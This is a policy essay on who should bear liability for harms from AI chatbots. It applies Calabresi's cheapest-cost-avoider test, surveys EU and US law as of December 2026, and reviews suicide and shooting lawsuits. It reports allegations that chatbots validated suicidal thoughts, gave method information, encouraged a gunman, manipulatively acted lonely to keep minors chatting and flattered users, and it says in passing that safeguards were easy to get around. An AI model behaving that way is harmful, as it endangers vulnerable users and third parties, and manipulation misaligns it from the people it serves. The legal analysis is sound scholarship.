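When a missing or failed safeguard leads to harm, courts and legislators can leave the loss with the victim or move it to the model developer, the app builder or the person who misused the AI. Their choice also affects future harm, because a company that expects to pay for a type of harm has a reason to prevent it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The loss should therefore fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", even if that party did nothing wrong.

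Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and scams written with the same chatbot cost them $2 billion a year. Each user could spend one minute a day checking for scams. If an hour of their time is worth $10, the total cost is:

**100 million users × 365 minutes ≈ 608 million hours ≈ $6.1 billion a year**

If this vigilance prevented half the losses, it would save $1 billion, far less than it cost. The developer could instead run a filter for $100 million a year. The filter would also block some honest requests, wasting six minutes of each user's time a year, worth another $100 million in total. If the filter prevented 30% of the losses, it would save $600 million at a total cost of $200 million. The developer is therefore the cheaper avoider, even though its filter prevents fewer losses than the users' vigilance.

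Under Calabresi's test, the developer should also pay for the $1.4 billion in losses that the filter misses. This gives the developer a reason to look for a better filter without a court having to work out what that filter would be. Under the more familiar negligence rule, the developer would pay only if it had failed to take a reasonable precaution.

Now suppose the scammers switch to altered open-weight models on their own computers. The developer's filter still costs $200 million but prevents only 3% of the losses. Users can hang up and call back on a number they trust. If two five-minute calls per user each year prevent half the losses, the user becomes the cheaper avoider.

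| Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| One minute of vigilance a day | $6.1 billion | $1 billion |
| Filter, while scammers use the developer's chatbot | $200 million | $600 million |
| Filter, after scammers switch to other models | $200 million | $60 million |
| Two calls back a year | $167 million | $1 billion |

The losses and success rates are invented, but the example shows why no party is always the cheapest avoider. Which party is cheapest depends on how often the user has to act and whether the vendor's safeguard can reach the person causing the harm.

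The user may be the cheapest avoider and still not act. If only one user in five called back, the calls would cost $33 million and save $200 million, but $1.8 billion in losses would remain. Leaving those losses with users gives them no new incentive to be careful, because they already lose their own money when they are careless. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi put the test differently, asking who is best placed to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost and then to act on that judgment. A frightened grandparent on the phone is badly placed to do either. Making the bank pay might prevent more harm, since the bank can hold the transfer.

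### When both sides could have prevented the harm

Sometimes two parties could each have easily prevented the harm. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) describes a cook who asks a chatbot for a nut-free recipe for an allergic friend and gets one that includes a cereal containing nuts. The cook could check the cereal box for nuts in a few seconds. The developer could improve how the model handles allergies, which would protect everyone who asks.

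Users would have less reason to check the model's answers if the developer always paid in full, and the developer would have less reason to improve the model if it never paid. Many courts deal with this through comparative fault, which reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the blame. Someone with a $100,000 loss who was 30% at fault would receive $70,000. But the allergic friend never used the chatbot, so it would be unfair to reduce the friend's compensation because the cook was careless.

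Shares of fault are also hard to measure when a product's design affects how careful people are. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the more prompts testers had seen, the less likely they were to refuse a dangerous command. A court that considered only the final click would blame the user for a habit the prompts had helped create.

### Do companies push responsibility onto users?

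Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) that companies promote individual responsibility to avoid regulation. The paper contrasts explaining problems by individual choices (the "i-frame") with explaining them by the system in which people choose (the "s-frame"). Its examples include the oil company BP, which popularized the idea of a personal carbon footprint. Chater and Loewenstein also criticize behavioral scientists, including themselves, for focusing on small changes in individual behavior and so distracting attention from taxes and regulation.

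Some experimental evidence supports the worry about distraction. In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in green energy by default. But the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This suggests governments can use both approaches if they are honest about the weaker one.

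Critics also reply that the division between individual and system is too sharp. A default setting affects individual choices, but a company or government sets it for everyone. Regulators can also use research on individuals to learn which rules will work.

American carmakers campaigned for seat belt laws partly to avoid having to install automatic protection, which is the behavior Chater and Loewenstein describe. Those laws still saved many lives. A company's motive for promoting an active safeguard is therefore a reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't show that the safeguard is useless.

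For AI, there is little evidence of such a strategy. OpenAI's support for scam training for older people is consistent with it, but also with a sincere wish to help. It would be more suspicious if a company promoted training while opposing a filter that would prevent more harm.

### Promises and terms of use

AI companies set out their own responsibilities in voluntary commitments and their users' responsibilities in terms of use. A company can usually change either document on its own. It can also close the account of a user who breaks the terms, but a user can do little if the company breaks a commitment.

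Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that large AI companies have followed only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on those commitments. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more. Still, the scores varied widely, as one would expect when nobody enforces the commitments, and voluntary fortification of corn flour was similarly uneven.

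OpenAI's terms from December 2024 required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, told users to check answers for accuracy, and generally capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past year. Such terms are an extremely active safeguard, because they protect only users who read and follow them. A ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm does not protect a teenager in crisis, though it may help the company in court.

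### The law in December 2026

The table lists the main laws and bills relevant to everyday users in the European Union and the United States as of December 5, 2026.

| Law or bill | Whom it binds | What it requires | Passive or active for users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation | Companies that supply or use AI | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | Passive | In force since February 2025 |
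| EU AI Act, sexual fakes | Mainly companies that supply AI | No AI designed to make intimate images without consent or child abuse material | Passive | Grace period ended December 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Model developers, app builders and publishers of deepfakes | Tell people they are talking to AI; mark or label generated content | Active | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software companies | Compensation for harm from defective products | Either, but favors passive | Covers products marketed after December 8, 2026 |
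| California SB 243 | App builders that offer companion chatbots | Suicide protocol, limits on sexual content for minors, AI notices, break reminders | Both | In force since January 2026 |
| New York companion law | App builders that offer AI companions | Suicide protocol and repeated AI notices | Both | In force since November 2025 |
| Washington HB 2225 | App builders that offer companion chatbots | No manipulative techniques to keep minors talking; AI notices; suicide protocol | Both | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
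| CHATBOT Act (US) | App builders | Controls that parents can set | Active | Pending in Congress |
| GUARD Act (US) | App builders | No AI companions for minors; age checks for everyone | Passive for minors; adults must prove their age | Pending in Congress |

The EU AI Act bans techniques that distort people's behavior by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban requires nothing of users, but its threshold is high. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that steered someone toward a sponsored novel, though it might cover one that steered them toward a ruinous loan.

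The transparency rules cover more products but rely on labels, a weaker safeguard. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That should get companies to add labels, but people find a message about as persuasive when they know it came from AI as when they don't.

The Act also divides duties along the supply chain. Developers of general-purpose models must give app builders enough information to understand a model's abilities and limits, although many free open-source models are exempt. This can help a toymaker choose a suitable model, but it protects the child only if the toymaker acts on the information. Further rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or education. A company that puts its own name on one of these systems, or substantially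 changes it, takes over the original supplier's duties. Few everyday chatbots fall into this category. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, under amendments that the law firm Cooley dates to July 27, 2026. The amendments did not postpone the transparency rules as a whole, which Cobalt, another law firm, says have applied since August 2.

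**The EU's new product liability rules** come closest to Calabresi's test. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and expressly counts software as a product. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and the particular needs of its intended users. A companion app for lonely people can therefore be defective because of behavior that would be harmless in a homework helper.

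Under the directive, if a defective model makes a toy unsafe, both the toymaker and the model's developer can be liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the toy's design or the toymaker's instructions. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and supplies it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer. This could apply to someone who retrains an open-weight model and sells the result. Free open-source software supplied outside any business is exempt.

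A company can't use its terms to exclude this liability. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but it can't reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party contributed to the harm. The cook's mistake therefore wouldn't reduce the allergic friend's claim. A court considers warnings when judging whether a product is defective, but according to the directive's preamble, warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

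Victims will often struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. If they can show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, the victim only has to show that the model was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The court must then presume that this is true, and the company can try to disprove it.

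The directive leaves important gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property and data, but it doesn't seem to cover money sent to a scammer. It also excludes products already on the market, so lawyers may argue over whether a heavily updated chatbot is a new product. Member states have until December 9 to write the rules into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported less than four months before the deadline that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve others had drafts. If a country is late, victims there generally can't rely on the directive to sue a private company.

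**American states** have focused mostly on regulating companion chatbots. California's SB 243 mixes strong and weak safeguards. It bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and referring users in danger to a crisis service. It also requires them to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break, although TikTok's experience suggests that such reminders achieve little. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

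SB 243's extra protections for children apply only to users the company knows are minors. A company that doesn't try to find out therefore has fewer duties, and even one that tries can miss children if it relies on age prediction. Washington's law targets manipulation more directly. For minors, it restricts techniques such as having a chatbot act lonely or abandoned when the user wants to leave, as several companion apps did in tests.

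Congress has not passed a comparable law. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote on November 30 that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications, according to Ambrose. The GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would keep minors off AI companions. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for defective design. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

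### The lawsuits over deaths and injuries

American courts may decide many of these questions before Congress does. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was liable.

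The leading case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, who was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance news site, reports that his family's suit includes claims for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to PC Gamer, the family alleges that ChatGPT told him his thoughts were valid and later gave him information about methods of suicide.

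OpenAI denies responsibility. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company argued that Raine had broken its terms and deliberately worked around its safety filters, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than 100 times. In its filing, OpenAI attributed his death at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

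The terms of use are a weak basis for dividing responsibility. A 16-year-old in a suicidal crisis is hardly best placed to prevent the harm, and American courts often let minors out of contracts. In most American states, a manufacturer also has to allow for misuse it could reasonably foresee, and it is hard to call this use unforeseeable when OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users.

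OpenAI has a better argument about the filters. Even a carefully designed system may fail if a user hides his intentions well enough, and a product isn't defective just because it isn't perfect. But the 100 referrals support both sides, because they show that a safeguard was working and also suggest that the system detected danger many times and let the conversations continue. Much may depend on whether OpenAI could have done more at that point, such as ending the conversation or alerting a person, without unreasonably burdening other users.

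Many more cases have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026 the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. Many of the California cases are now in a single coordinated proceeding. As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for any of the deaths.

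Other suits concern harm to people who weren't using the chatbot. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A broad duty to warn might push developers to report many harmless users to the police. But a developer liable only for what it actually knew has a reason not to look for signs of danger.

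Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida did. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite its age ratings of 12+ and 13+, chatbots that flatter users and imitate emotion, and safeguards that are easy to get around. In the Raine case, OpenAI blames the user for getting around its safeguards, while the states treat the ease of doing so as a fault in the product.

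If the states win, companies' public statements about safety will become partly enforceable, even when no law requires the safeguards they describe. That would help parents who rely on those statements. It might also lead companies to promise less, which is one reason the law should also require specific protections.

### A duty of care or targeted rules?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to give chatbot companies a general duty of reasonable care toward minors and to make them test their products for harm to children and publish the results. It estimates the number of children at stake from a survey in which 86% of those aged 9 to 17 used or interacted with AI, 24% of them daily. It argues that under such a law, OpenAI would probably have found the missed crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens and had to fix them before launch.

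That is plausible, since an outside group found the problem with a few thousand prompts. A general duty also covers products that don't exist yet, whereas a 2023 law about on-screen chatbots might have left out talking teddy bears.

But a duty of "reasonable" care doesn't specify how many missed referrals are too many. Until courts answer such questions, a cautious company might block useful conversations or exclude teenagers altogether. Ambrose objects to laws based on vague definitions of harm and warns that the nearly 100 state chatbot bills counted by August 2026 could produce a confusing patchwork of laws.

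Ambrose's alternative depends less on parents than it first appears to. Besides parental controls and digital literacy, it includes disclosure of paid content, standards for AI that provides licensed professional services, and rules on how chatbots handle children's suicidal thoughts. Ambrose also advises lawmakers against relying on warning labels, which fits the evidence that labels have little effect. The two sides disagree less about whether some protections should be automatic than about who should decide how children use chatbots and whether the law should impose a general duty.

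Parental control makes most sense where families reasonably want different things, such as how long a 16-year-old may chat in the evening. It is a poor safeguard against a chatbot failing to refer a user in crisis to help, because parents can't test the chatbot's responses and few seem to use the controls in individual apps. The vendor can clearly prevent this failure more easily than parents can.

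A duty of care also works less well when a company has little money, as Character.AI's bankruptcy illustrates. A company that runs out of money can't fully compensate the people it harmed, and the prospect of large claims does little to deter a start-up with few assets to lose. Disney has opened the bidding at $20 million for a license to Character.AI's technology and is hiring much of its staff, so the technology may outlast the company that faced the claims. Lawmakers could require companies to carry insurance, or make them pass certain tests before selling to children, so that protection doesn't depend on a successful lawsuit.

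### What experts and the public think

Experts mostly place responsibility on developers and governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 specialists, conducted in late 2025. The specialists anonymously rated how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily), then read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had the same for most. Users received at most a moderate rating, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

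The 24 risks included weapons, environmental damage and the concentration of power, which an ordinary user can do almost nothing about. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to who should prevent a bail-money scam. The researchers also defined responsibility as a mixture of who should act, who can act and who contributes to the harm, so a high rating might reflect any of the three.

Members of the public gave similar answers when Li and colleagues asked 960 American adults who should address the potential harms of generative AI. In open-ended responses, 48.9% mentioned government, 46.7% AI companies and 11.6% users, while 29.5% wanted a shared effort. Those who didn't mention users may still think users bear some responsibility. The sample was also unusual, since 93% used generative AI. Participants readily noticed wrong answers from AI but seldom mentioned problems in how companies build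 their models, so some may have overlooked harms that only a developer could prevent.

Other surveys have found different results. Li and colleagues cite one in which Americans assigned significantly more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for particular harms. Reading articles about the dangers of AI made people more pessimistic about it but had little or no effect on how they ranked users and developers. People's views about blame may therefore be fairly stable, at least over a single session.

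Stable or widely shared views can still be wrong about what works. Neither survey measured what a safeguard costs, how much harm it prevents or how many people would use it, and Calabresi's test depends on all three. Fairness matters as well as cost, since it may be unfair to leave a loss with an innocent person who could have avoided it cheaply. Opinion matters more to whether a rule will last. Motorists resented the starter lock, for example, and got rid of it even though it worked.
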